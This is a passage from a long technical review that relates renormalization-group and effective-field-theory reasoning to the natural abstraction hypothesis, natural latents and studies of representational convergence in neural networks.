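Fermi's interaction is irrelevant in the RG sense, meaning its coupling shrinks at larger scales, yet it causes muons to decay. No stronger interaction turns a muon into an electron, so the decay is observable even though the interaction is weak. A dictionary in the paper by Lin and colleagues pairs "irrelevant operator" with "noise" and "relevant operator" with "feature". This pairing is loose, because a shrinking coupling is negligible only in comparison with something larger that produces the same effect.

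### The decoupling theorem

Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved in 1975 that heavy particles drop out of low-energy physics under certain conditions. Consider a theory that contains light particles and a heavy particle of mass M. At energies far below M, the theorem allows the heavy particle only two kinds of effect: it may shift the parameters of the theory of the light particles, and it may add corrections that vanish as M grows. In the notation of *Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory*,

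Γ(g, m, M) = Z^(n/2) Γ̃(g̃, m̃) + O(1/M).

Γ describes the interaction of n light particles in the full theory. Γ̃ describes the same interaction in a theory without the heavy particle, which has a new coupling g̃ and a new mass m̃. Z rescales the light field.

For example, the strength of the electric force changes slowly with energy, and every charged particle contributes to the change. Manohar shows that a particle of mass M stops contributing at energies far below M. At an energy of M/10, its contribution is about 0.2 per cent of the full value. The particle leaves a lasting shift in the strength of the force, but measurements at low energy already include that shift.

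Crowther (2014), in *Appearing Out of Nowhere*, lists three conditions for large-scale laws not to depend on small-scale detail. The full theory must be renormalizable (a finite number of measured parameters must absorb all its infinities), the light and heavy masses must be well separated, and the energies must be small compared with the heavy masses. *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* adds that the theory must remain renormalizable once the heavy particle is gone. *Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory* also excludes theories with either of two features found in the Standard Model: chiral fermions, whose left-handed and right-handed forms interact differently, and spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the lowest-energy state lacks a symmetry that the laws have.

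Symmetry breaking is a problem because it generates masses of the form M = gv, where v is a constant shared by many particles. *TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) explains that raising v makes the light particles heavy too. Raising g instead makes the interaction stronger along with the mass, so a correction proportional to g/M stays at 1/v however heavy the particle becomes.

The top quark is the standard example of a heavy particle that affects physics at lower energies. Its partner, the bottom quark, is about forty times lighter, and this mismatch changes the relative strength of two forms of the weak force. *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* (Brivio and Trott, 2017) gives a formula in which the change grows as the square of the top quark's mass. At 173 GeV, the change is about 0.9 per cent. Physicists used effects of this kind to estimate the top quark's mass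 before its discovery in 1995. The paper also discusses rare decays of particles called kaons. A symmetry forbids these decays at leading order, but heavy quarks break the symmetry, and their small contribution becomes the main one.

### What passes from small scales to large

Even where decoupling holds, a few microscopic parameters still affect large-scale behavior. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a relative departure of 0.001 from the critical temperature doubles each time the resolution is halved, reaching 1.024 after ten steps, when each block is 1,024 lattice spacings wide. The sample is practically indistinguishable from a critical one up to distances of about a hundred spacings, but it is plainly ordered or disordered over many thousands. In contrast, a coupling that shrinks by a factor of four per step falls to about a millionth of its starting value over the same ten steps.

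The critical exponents are universal, but the critical temperature depends on small-scale detail, as the three lattices in the first section showed. Iron loses its magnetism at about 1,040 kelvin and nickel at about 630. Their magnetism fades in almost the same way near the transition, but predicting either temperature requires knowing how strongly the atoms in that metal interact.

Symmetries also survive coarse-graining and can change results by many orders of magnitude. Two photons can scatter off each other because electrons and their antiparticles briefly appear between them. Gauge invariance, a symmetry of electromagnetism, forbids the simplest interaction, which has dimension four, and the first permitted ones have dimension eight. Manohar finds that, for light of energy ω, the symmetry reduces the scattering by a factor of (ω/mₑ)⁸, where mₑ is the electron's mass. He puts this at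 48 orders of magnitude for light of one electronvolt, although the eighth power of 1/511,000 is closer to 46.

### Which parameters remain measurable

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured how much information about microscopic parameters remains in coarse observations. They used the Fisher information, which *Bayesian Renormalization* uses to define scale. For a model with several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix. Each eigenvector is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how much one observation reveals about that combination. If an eigenvalue falls a hundredfold, an experimenter needs a hundred times as much data to estimate that combination with the same accuracy.

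Their simplest model is a line of sites on which particles hop at random. At each step, a particle stays where it is or moves up to three sites in either direction. Seven parameters, each equal to 1/7, set the probabilities of these outcomes. All particles start at one site, and the experimenter records how many are at each site after t steps. After one step, each site's count measures one parameter directly, so all seven eigenvalues equal one. At later times, the counts depend on all the parameters together, and the eigenvalues separate. The table gives their approximate behaviour at late times, from Machta and colleagues' formula.

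| What the combination changes | Eigenvalue grows as | Change when t increases fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^(3/2) | × 8 |
| Average drift | t^(1/2) | × 2 |
| Diffusion constant (rate of spreading) | t^(−1/2) | ÷ 2 |
| Lopsidedness of the distribution | t^(−3/2) | ÷ 8 |
| Weight of its tails | t^(−5/2) | ÷ 32 |

This explains why the diffusion equation has only terms for creation, drift and spreading. If nothing creates or destroys particles and there is no drift, the diffusion constant dominates. It cannot be zero in a random process, so the terms in the lower rows of the table never dominate. Machta and colleagues give the example of water, where one cannot infer a molecule's bond angle from how fast a particle diffuses through the water and does not need the angle to describe the diffusion.

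They also simulated a 64 × 64 Ising lattice at its critical point, with 13 parameters that included a magnetic field and couplings between spins at several short distances. They kept the same parameters while repeatedly hiding half of the remaining spins in a chessboard pattern. When all the spins were visible, the critical temperature and the magnetic field had the largest eigenvalues, and the others clustered at lower values. As more spins were hidden, the two largest eigenvalues hardly changed and the rest shrank.

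Machta and colleagues' scaling argument predicts that each halving of resolution divides the eigenvalue by 4 for a marginal coupling and by 64 or 1,024 for the next two kinds of irrelevant coupling. These factors follow the derivation in the supplement, which differs from the formula in one of the paper's captions. The factor of 4 comes only from having a quarter as many spins to observe. They report quantitative agreement between the prediction and the simulation.

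They then compared both systems with models from other fields, including a network of reactions in living cells, radioactive decay and a neural network. The eigenvalues of all these models spread over many orders of magnitude. Measuring the weakest parameter combination in their comparison would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data as measuring the strongest. They call the weak combinations "sloppy" and the strong ones "stiff". Most of these models have no obvious scale to coarse-grain over, so the resemblance suggests that a few parameters can be enough even where nobody can carry out an RG step.

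Sloppiness depends on both the model and the observations. Neither the hopping model nor the Ising model is sloppy when every microscopic event is visible, and Machta and colleagues expect no hierarchy in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the simplification seen in sloppy models parameter-space compression. It distinguishes this from state-space compression, in which a coarse summary of a system's current state predicts its future better than the microscopic components do. RG involves both, but a system could have one without the other.

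### Where the insensitivity fails

Some couplings shrink at larger scales but still cannot be set to zero, and these are called dangerously irrelevant. In Landau's theory, a magnet with magnetization m has energy tm² + um⁴. Below the critical temperature t is negative, and the energy is lowest at m² = |t|/2u. In a five-dimensional magnet u halves at each doubling of scale, so it is irrelevant, but setting it to zero would make the magnetization infinite. A scaling argument that ignores u predicts that the magnetization vanishes as the 3/4 power of the distance from the critical temperature, but the correct power is 1/2. Something similar happens in certain three-dimensional magnets, where a weak preference for particular directions has no effect at the critical point but determines which way the magnetization points below it.

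**Long-range interactions.** Manohar calls locality the key ingredient of an EFT, and forces that reach across a whole system can violate it. The first section's chain of spins with nearest-neighbour coupling never orders above absolute zero, but Freeman Dyson proved in 1969 that a chain does order at low temperature if its couplings fall with distance as 1/r^1.5. In two-dimensional magnets whose couplings fall as a power of distance, like the 1/r³ magnet that de Mello Koch and colleagues simulated, the spin's scaling dimension changes continuously with that power over a range of powers. The rate at which the force weakens is a microscopic detail, yet it appears unchanged in the largest-scale law. Physicists can often repair the coarse description by including the long-range force explicitly. Fermi's theory drops the W but can keep the photon, which has no mass and so carries the electric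 force over any distance.

The Higgs boson, the particle associated with the masses of the W and the quarks, has a mass of 125 GeV. Its mass term has dimension two, so the coupling quadruples each time the length scale doubles. If new physics exists at 10¹⁵ GeV, the two scales are 43 doublings apart, and the coupling grows by a factor of almost 10²⁶ between them. To end at the observed value, it has to start within about one part in 10²⁶ of a critical value, much as an experimenter must tune a magnet's temperature to see large fluctuations. Nobody knows what would cause this tuning. Physicists call this the hierarchy problem, and "naturalness" is the requirement that a theory not need such tuning.

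*Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) defends the naturalness requirement on the ground that effective field theories (EFTs) are useful only because different scales are largely independent. Manohar rejects the requirement. He argues that low-energy quantities are sensitive to high-energy parameters only when computed from them, and that the sensitivity disappears if one uses parameters measured at low energy. He compares the Higgs problem to the near-perfect match between the apparent sizes of the Sun and the Moon, which also needs no deep explanation. *Two Notions of Naturalness* (Williams, 2018) takes a middle position. It argues that nothing in the structure of an EFT limits how strongly its predictions depend on parameters defined at the cutoff, so an unnatural theory breaks the "spirit, though not the letter" of the relationship between scales.

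Manohar is right that the fine-tuning of the Higgs mass does not make an effective field theory any less accurate for someone who can measure that mass. The tuning matters when deriving the mass from a finer theory, because this requires knowing the finer theory's parameters to about 26 digits. Predictions are insensitive to small-scale detail when they start from measured large-scale parameters, but they can be extremely sensitive to it when they start from the finer theory.

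**Chaotic amplification.** The equations of fluid flow are a robust large-scale law, since they need only a few quantities, such as density and viscosity, to describe water or air. The flow itself can still depend on tiny disturbances. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an error of one part in a thousand grows to the size of the weather pattern in about 20 days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate adds only about 20 days. Averages such as a region's typical rainfall can remain predictable. RG and EFT concern such averages and the laws behind them, and do not guarantee that a coarse picture of today's state determines next month's.

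### What large-scale data cannot reveal

If many microscopic theories lead to the same large-scale behaviour, we cannot tell from that behaviour which theory is true. The muon's lifetime determines G_F, which depends on the W's coupling and mass only through the ratio g/M. A W with twice the mass and twice the coupling would give the same lifetime, apart from the correction of one part per million. Even a perfect lifetime measurement would not distinguish the two cases because, as Ferroglia and colleagues explain, physicists define G_F from the lifetime itself, so its measured value absorbs the correction.

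Other measurements can distinguish the W's effect from a change in G_F. *Leptonic μ- and τ-decays* shows that the W affects different parts of the pattern of emitted electrons differently, which no single change in G_F can reproduce. Detecting this requires an accuracy of about one part in a million. Experiments at higher energy are usually easier. Physicists first determined the mass of the Z, the W's neutral counterpart, from the way a left-right asymmetry in electron scattering changed with energy. Manohar also points out that a hidden short-distance scale is much easier to find in precise long-distance data if one already knows it exists.

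The search for physics beyond the Standard Model shows how many possibilities long-distance data leave open. Physicists treat the Standard Model as the low-energy limit of an unknown theory and add every permitted interaction of dimension six. There are 2,499 of these, each with its own unknown coefficient. In the draft paper *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, King (2025) compares the search for that theory to enhancing a grainy photograph, which nobody can do without inventing detail.

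Large-scale data may give a learner little information about the small-scale rules that produced them, as a hopping particle shows. Under rule A, the particle stays put with probability 1/2 and moves one site left or right with probability 1/4 each. Under rule B, it stays put with probability 11/16, moves one site with probability 1/8 in each direction, and moves two sites with probability 1/32 in each direction. Both rules spread particles at the same rate, and after 100 steps both produce nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about seven sites and only slight differences in the tails.

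After one step, about seven particles are enough to make the difference between the rules as large as the sampling error. Comparing the tails takes about 27,000 particles after 100 steps and about 2.7 million after 1,000. A learner trained only on late-time data therefore has almost no information about which rule is true, and learning the true rule would barely improve its accuracy. If it settles on one rule anyway, the choice is a result of its design and training. Data from earlier times would solve this problem, but a better algorithm would not, because the late-time data contain too little information.

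### Autonomous laws and chosen observables

Philosophers disagree about whether this insensitivity makes higher-level laws autonomous, meaning that they hold and explain phenomena independently of the finer theory. Robert Batterman has argued since the early 2000s that RG explains universality by showing that most details make no difference, something a detailed account of any one system could not do. *Bottoms Up* (2022) describes Cao and Schweber's more radical 1993 proposal that physics has no final theory, only an endless tower of EFTs. Williams defends a more moderate "effective realism", trusting the entities and relationships in an EFT that physicists can detect, measure or derive in several independent ways.

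*Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) reports Laura Ruetsche's objection that the RG argument is less general than it appears. RG compares theories only within a chosen space, and the true high-energy theory may lie outside that space and may not be a quantum field theory at all. Long-range magnets show that this concern is legitimate. The exponents of the two-dimensional Ising model are universal within the space of short-range couplings, but adding a force that falls as 1/r³ leaves that space and changes them. The objection weakens the claim that any finer theory would have led to the same EFT, but it does not undermine an EFT that experiments have already confirmed at its own scale.

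Alexander Franklin distinguishes two kinds of autonomy, as *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) reports. Large-scale dynamics are autonomous from microstates if they do not depend on the small-scale state, and autonomous from microlaws if they do not depend on the parameters of the small-scale theory. Of the failures above, chaotic amplification limits autonomy from microstates, since a small disturbance changes the later flow while the laws stay the same. The Higgs mass threatens autonomy from microlaws, since a tiny change in a high-energy parameter would change it greatly. The same paper describes a weaker form of autonomy, in which nothing outside a theory's range seriously disturbs its predictions, and this is enough to justify using an EFT.

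King, in contrast, makes abstraction relative to the phenomenon being explained. A model of a pendulum may omit the string's mass if the question is about the period to the nearest tenth of a second, but perhaps not if the answer must be more precise. Different questions can therefore lead from the same full theory to different abstract models. In King's account, an EFT such as Fermi's explains muon decay because it stands in for the Standard Model, which justifies every omission. But physicists used Fermi's theory successfully for decades before the Standard Model existed, so judging that an EFT works cannot require the fuller theory. King grants that other arguments might show such theories to be explanatory.

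Castellani (2002), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, cites the physicist Howard Georgi's definition of an effective theory as an appropriate description of the "important" physics in a given range of conditions. Which physics is important depends on the question. The weak force shifts hydrogen's energy levels by only about 10⁻¹³ electronvolts, so almost any calculation can ignore it. But it is also the leading reason why atoms respond differently to left and right, because the electric and strong forces treat the two alike. An effective theory built for the energy levels would therefore omit the weak force, while one built for this left-right difference has to include it.

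Once an investigator has chosen an observable and a tolerable error, which details matter is a question of fact, and the same details often matter for many observables. Near its critical point, the Ising model's magnetization, heat capacity and correlations all depend on the same two relevant parameters, so investigators studying different large-scale properties need the same coarse variables. They need different ones when an observable would be zero without some weak interaction, as with the left-right difference in atoms.

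## Whether different learners arrive at the same coarse variables

Some researchers think that much of the world works like a magnet near its critical point, where physicists who study different properties need the same few variables. On this view, a person, an animal and a neural network would settle on many of the same summaries of their surroundings. Their usual example is a mouse that flees from a cat. Noise soon drowns out the effect of each moving hair, so knowing how the hairs move would not help the mouse. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, and they would affect a bird or a robot in the same place. Learners with different goals can therefore need the same variables, because few variables have effects at a distance.

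John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, calls the idea that different learners arrive at the same coarse variables the natural abstraction hypothesis. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he describes abstraction as "mostly about the structure of the world". *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, defines these abstractions as summaries with relatively few dimensions that keep the information needed for prediction. Wentworth has a practical interest in the hypothesis. *Convergence of abstractions* explains that people express their values in terms of the abstractions they use, so an AI system could act on those values only if it had sufficiently precise versions of the same abstractions.

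### Information that survives a long chain

The first mathematical result came from Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), which compares the world to a game of telephone, where players pass a whispered message down a line. If M₀ is the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on are the later versions, each depending on the past only through the one before it, then the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never increases with n. It is also never negative, so it approaches a limit, and near that limit each step loses almost no information about M₀.

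If a step loses nothing at all, then Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ must support the same conclusions about M₀. This means that there are functions f with

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability one,

and that Mₙ bears on M₀ only through the value of fₙ. One can take fₙ(Mₙ) to be the probability distribution of M₀ given Mₙ. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a note by Leon Lang, treats the case of finitely many possible messages. There, two successive versions carry equal information about M₀ exactly when every possible pair of them gives the same distribution for M₀.

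In physical systems, the messages are layers that separate a region from everything beyond it. Around a hot toaster they are shells of air, and in a closed box of gas they are the states of all the molecules at successive times. Collisions scramble the molecules' positions but leave the energy, the number of molecules and the volume unchanged, and physicists describe a gas by such quantities. In the Ising chain, nothing passes unchanged from one spin to the next, so the information that two spins share falls towards zero with distance.

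A quantity can also survive without any perfect copy if there are many imperfect ones. Suppose someone copies the length of a piece of string with a random error of standard deviation σ, discards the original, and repeats this with each copy. After n rounds the error has a standard deviation of σ√n, so the original length is eventually lost. If the person instead cuts two copies of every string in each round, the first round adds σ²/2 to the variance of the average length, the second adds σ²/4, and so on. These add up to σ², so the average of the final strings is as accurate as a single copy made directly from the original.

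The theorem is weaker than its applications suggest. A commenter on the essay called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since anyone who wants to predict M₀ can always keep the distribution of M₀ and discard the rest. The theorem shows that this distribution converges, but it doesn't show that the distribution is simple. It also assumes a single M₀ chosen in advance, and predicting different targets could require different summaries.

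### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace the chain with a direct question about two learners. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers. They call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

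- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Both conditions can hold approximately. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains given only one part.

A loaded die shows how the conditions work. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair dice and loaded dice that land on six one time in four. Someone draws a die and rolls it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 rolls, X₂ the last 500, and Λ the type of die. Given the type, the first half of the rolls gives no information about the second, so mediation is exact. The uncertainty about the type starts at 1 bit. A single roll reduces it to 0.992 bits, while 500 rolls reduce it to only about 0.04 bits, enough to guess the type correctly about 99 per cent of the time. Redundancy therefore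 holds with an error of about 0.04 bits.

Bob can use any other latent that makes the two halves independent. He might have estimated the exact probability of every face, or memorised the first 500 rolls. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent determines Alice's with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is about 0.08 bits. This holds because anything each half reveals on its own must also be contained in whatever makes the halves independent.

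Conversely, only natural latents guarantee a translation. Bob may legitimately memorise either the first half or the second, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each half determines her latent. If Bob's latent is natural too, the two latents determine each other.

The division into halves matters because if every roll counted as a separate part, redundancy would fail, since one roll reveals almost nothing, and the error bound would grow with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell calculate a bound for a similar case, in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the first result, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits. A direct estimate gives about 0.04 bits, so the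 bound is loose but useful.

Many systems have no exact natural latent. For a system of two parts, one exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that can be determined from either part alone. Two neighbouring spins in the Ising chain usually agree, but no property of one always matches a property of the other, so they have no exact natural latent.

### The physicists' criterion

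Real-space mutual information (RSMI) chooses the coarse variable H to keep the information that a block V shares with a distant environment E. This looks similar to what *The Telephone Theorem* and *Natural Latents* describe, but neither mentions RG, so the comparison is an inference from the definitions.

Because H depends only on V, the information that V and E still share given H is I(V;E) − I(H;E). Maximising I(H;E) therefore minimises the mediation error as Wentworth and Lorell measure it. RSMI has no counterpart to redundancy, because E does not have to determine H. If H had more values than it needed, it could record the planted spins of the dimer test without reducing I(H;E). Redundancy would exclude those spins because distant regions carry no information about them.

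The two-dimensional Ising model shows how much this difference matters. Below the critical temperature, each region is enough to infer the whole magnet's direction, and distant regions are nearly independent given that direction, so the direction is an approximate natural latent. Well above the critical temperature, distant regions share almost no information, so a latent would have almost nothing to summarise.

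The two approaches disagree at the critical point. For a cylinder with a buffer as long as its circumference, the magnetizations at the two ends of the buffer have a correlation of 0.46. If each could take only two values, seeing one would allow a correct guess of the other 73 per cent of the time. The magnetization is therefore far from a natural latent, although it is the most relevant quantity in the RG sense. In the plane, the information that a surrounding ring holds about a small block falls as the inverse quarter power of the ring's radius. A ring 10,000 times as wide still holds about a tenth as much, but the limit is zero, so under the telephone theorem all of it is lost. RG ranks quantities by how slowly their influence fades, whereas the telephone theorem only separates those whose influence fades completely from the rest.

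### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's programme. They gave full proofs where he had only sketched them, and distinguished two claims that people often conflate: that many learners converge on the same abstractions, and that abstractions are functions of information repeated across many parts of a system. They found the convergence claim somewhat plausible but thought the theorems gave it little support.

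The reviewers' main complaint was that the theorems do not cover the most important parts of the hypothesis. For example, the telephone theorem does not show that the surviving information has few dimensions, although Wentworth had described this as nearly proven. Wentworth agreed that he had claimed too much, having assumed from experience with physics that there would be few perfectly conserved quantities. He also told the reviewers that he had made an error in his proof of a related claim, that distributions given an abstraction take a simple exponential form. He put the chance that this claim is false at 80 per cent.

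The theorems of that time also concerned infinite distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases it long before it could reach another galaxy. Most useful abstractions likewise involve information that lasts only over limited distances. Wentworth accepted the point and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem avoids this objection because it doesn't require a limit and allows errors of known size.

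Another objection is that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always either both to the left of a point or both to the right. Each position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the redundancy would disappear. Wentworth replied that the physical world has a preferred division because influences act locally, and that no learner's senses would deliver a mixture of five distant patches of space as one variable. Jenner was not convinced, since physicists routinely use the centre of mass of many particles, and many small local changes of variables can add up to a global one. The 2025 theorem does not settle this because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

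The most serious gap concerns how learners encode what they know. Mutual information doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract that information. An encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and be useless to anyone without the key. Wentworth agreed and said that encoding had become his main topic, but the 2025 theorem is still stated only in terms of information. Bob could store the first 500 rolls in encrypted form, and his latent would still make the halves independent and determine the type of die. Alice would know that a translation exists but have no practical way to carry it out.

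Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed to the lack of experiments, almost two years after Wentworth had announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and preferred to find the right theory before producing evidence to convince others.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile begun to test convergence directly. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

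Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. The average fraction that matched is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which would be about 0.01 by chance and 1 if the two models agreed completely. The score rose with the quality of the language model but was not high. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for one typical pair of models, which is between one and two matches out of ten.

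Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities of all pairs of inputs at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with the size of the networks even if they have nothing in common. For two sets of random noise with eight times as many dimensions as inputs, the standard formula gives an expected CKA of about 0.89. Real representations are less spread out, but their CKA is also biased upward. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

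Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and recalculating the best match each time, to find what chance would produce. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

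Koepke and colleagues also questioned comparing models by their nearest neighbours. With only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours can be quite unlike it, and two models may agree on them only because nothing closer is available. With 15 million images, the agreement score for the same pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model may then pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The score for pairs of models of the same kind also stayed stable. They found that vision and language models agree on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but organise the detail within categories differently. Stronger language models and richer captions did not close the gap.

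This result counts against the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, but it is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. The information that photographs and captions share is the category, since most captions contain little about pose and a car's make may be hard to see in a photograph.

### Why the studies disagree

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of the conflict arises because some measures are stricter than others. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on every set of neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on all distances. They also repeated the neighbour test on collections of photographs that grew from 256 to 16,384 images. With ten neighbours, the median score for pairs of one vision model and one language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The score fell much more slowly for pairs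 of vision models, and hardly at all for copies of one language model trained from different random starts.

Their analysis also weakens the argument that different learners disagree on distances. The table shows how closely the CKA score follows model size in four families of language models, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Family | Best match over layers, uncorrected | Best match over layers, corrected for chance |
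|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The correction subtracts roughly the largest score that chance would produce in any layer, and in the first three families the amount subtracted grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign after correction in all four families. They therefore regard convergence on distances as an open question. The evidence for and against it is fragile, since two of the families contain only three sizes of model, and at the middle layers of BLOOMZ, scaling the data differently changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00.

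*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defends a form of global agreement by comparing minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the neighbour test.

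Koepke and colleagues review studies from 2025 that suggest alignment depends on the data. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that alignment varies with how much information two kinds of data share, and Hadgi and colleagues found weaker alignment for networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes. Schnaus and colleagues matched images with text without any paired examples, but only on sets of 100 categories. Reviewers still disagree about the evidence as a whole. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but notes that researchers do not agree on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment is spurious correlation. That concern applies more to uncorrected CKA than to neighbour scores, which held up after the correction for chance.

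Even real agreement between these models would be limited evidence that the world alone determines the abstractions. People wrote the text, chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so the models could be converging on human concepts in their data. Models that learn from the consequences of actions would be a more independent test, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes that case as largely unexplored.

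### What the training process decides

Shi and colleagues also proved theorems about when two training runs agree. In a linear autoencoder, one matrix compresses the input and another reconstructs it. Stretching the compressed representation in one direction and adjusting the second matrix to compensate leaves every output unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the stretch. Under plain gradient descent, the stretch depends on the random starting weights. In their experiments, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs did in the infinite-data limit. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples.

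A second theorem covers two learners that have different objectives but both learn which examples belong together. Given enough data, they agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. In simulations with eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order with 268 million examples, and 94 of 96 did with 17 billion. These are small, idealised models, and experiments on image networks contradicted several of the predictions. For instance, networks trained without weight decay agreed on neighbours in all 96 pairs at the larger of two sample sizes, although Shi and colleagues had expected agreement there to be unreliable.

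In these models the data determine some features of a representation and the learner determines others. Natural latents don't depend on the features the learner determines, since stretching a representation changes its distances but not its information. Two networks could therefore contain the same natural latents even if they score poorly on every test of geometric similarity. Similar geometry also doesn't guarantee that two networks contain any natural latents. A more direct test would be to find a latent that meets both conditions in one network, then measure how accurately it can be computed from the other and how much computation that takes.

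### Chairs and promises

Most human concepts do not resemble the variables that RG selects. The magnetization of a block is an average over many sites that all follow the same rule, and it matters because it varies slowly over long distances. A chair has a definite size, and blurring a photograph of a room removes the chairs before the walls. A promise has no size, and a few words can be enough to make one. Scaling dimensions and universality therefore give no direct support to the claim that different learners would share these concepts.

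The best reply is that redundancy does not require a length scale. Any large sample of chairs shows what chairs are generally like, just as many rolls of a die show its bias. Once that general pattern is known, the details of one chair barely help predict those of another. The pattern is then an approximate natural latent over the whole collection, although no single chair determines it. Similarly, a tree's genetic sequence is worth summarising because there are many similar trees. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, most of its sequence would predict nothing elsewhere. A promise leaves traces in the speaker's memory, the listener's memory and what both do later, and several of these are enough to reveal it. Concepts that influential people use also help predict what those people do, so a learner that lives among humans has a reason to acquire "promise" whether or not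 physics singles it out.

This reply makes some concepts natural only where people are present, which is a weaker claim than the one about temperature. It also leaves out some cases. The number three does not obviously fit the definition, because you can't tell from any single object in a group of three that there are three. *Convergence of abstractions* notes that people disagree about whether a colour is blue or green, and about how "freedom" applies to a given situation.

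Another difficulty is that the reply starts from the concept. A comment on the essay *natural latents the concepts* contrasts starting from "dogs are things" with the history of thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things and reached entropy later. The RSMI experiments came closer to the way thermodynamics developed, because the network found the dimers' electric field from raw samples. Wentworth and Lorell's own examples are a coin, a die, a gas and a random process with slow and fast parts, and they calculate an error bound only for the coin. To make the same case for chairs, someone would have to extract a latent from data about many chairs without using the label, then measure how far it falls short of each condition.

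## What a learner keeps as its capacity grows

As a learner's capacity grows, meaning the amount it can store and compute, it might keep its coarse variables and add finer ones, much as physicists keep a large-scale theory when they find the smaller-scale theory beneath it. It might keep the same information in coordinates that other learners don't use. Or it might drop the coarse variables because its goals depend on fine detail. RG reasoning supports each outcome under different conditions.

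### Features that enter one at a time

In the information bottleneck, the weight β behaves like capacity, because the best code stores more information as β rises. Most bottleneck problems require numerical methods, but the problem has an exact solution when the variables are jointly Gaussian. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (Kline and Palmer, 2021) compares that solution with RG.

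Suppose the input consists of independent features, each with a correlation r to its own part of the target. The best code either ignores a feature or stores a copy of it with some random noise. It stores the feature only if

β > 1/r².

A learner keeps a feature once β, the weight on information about the target, exceeds 1/r², where r is the feature's correlation across the buffer. Gordon and colleagues found this threshold for the magnetization. Above it, the feature takes ½ log₂[(β − 1)r²/(1 − r²)] bits to store and provides ½ log₂[(β − 1)/(β(1 − r²))] bits about the target.

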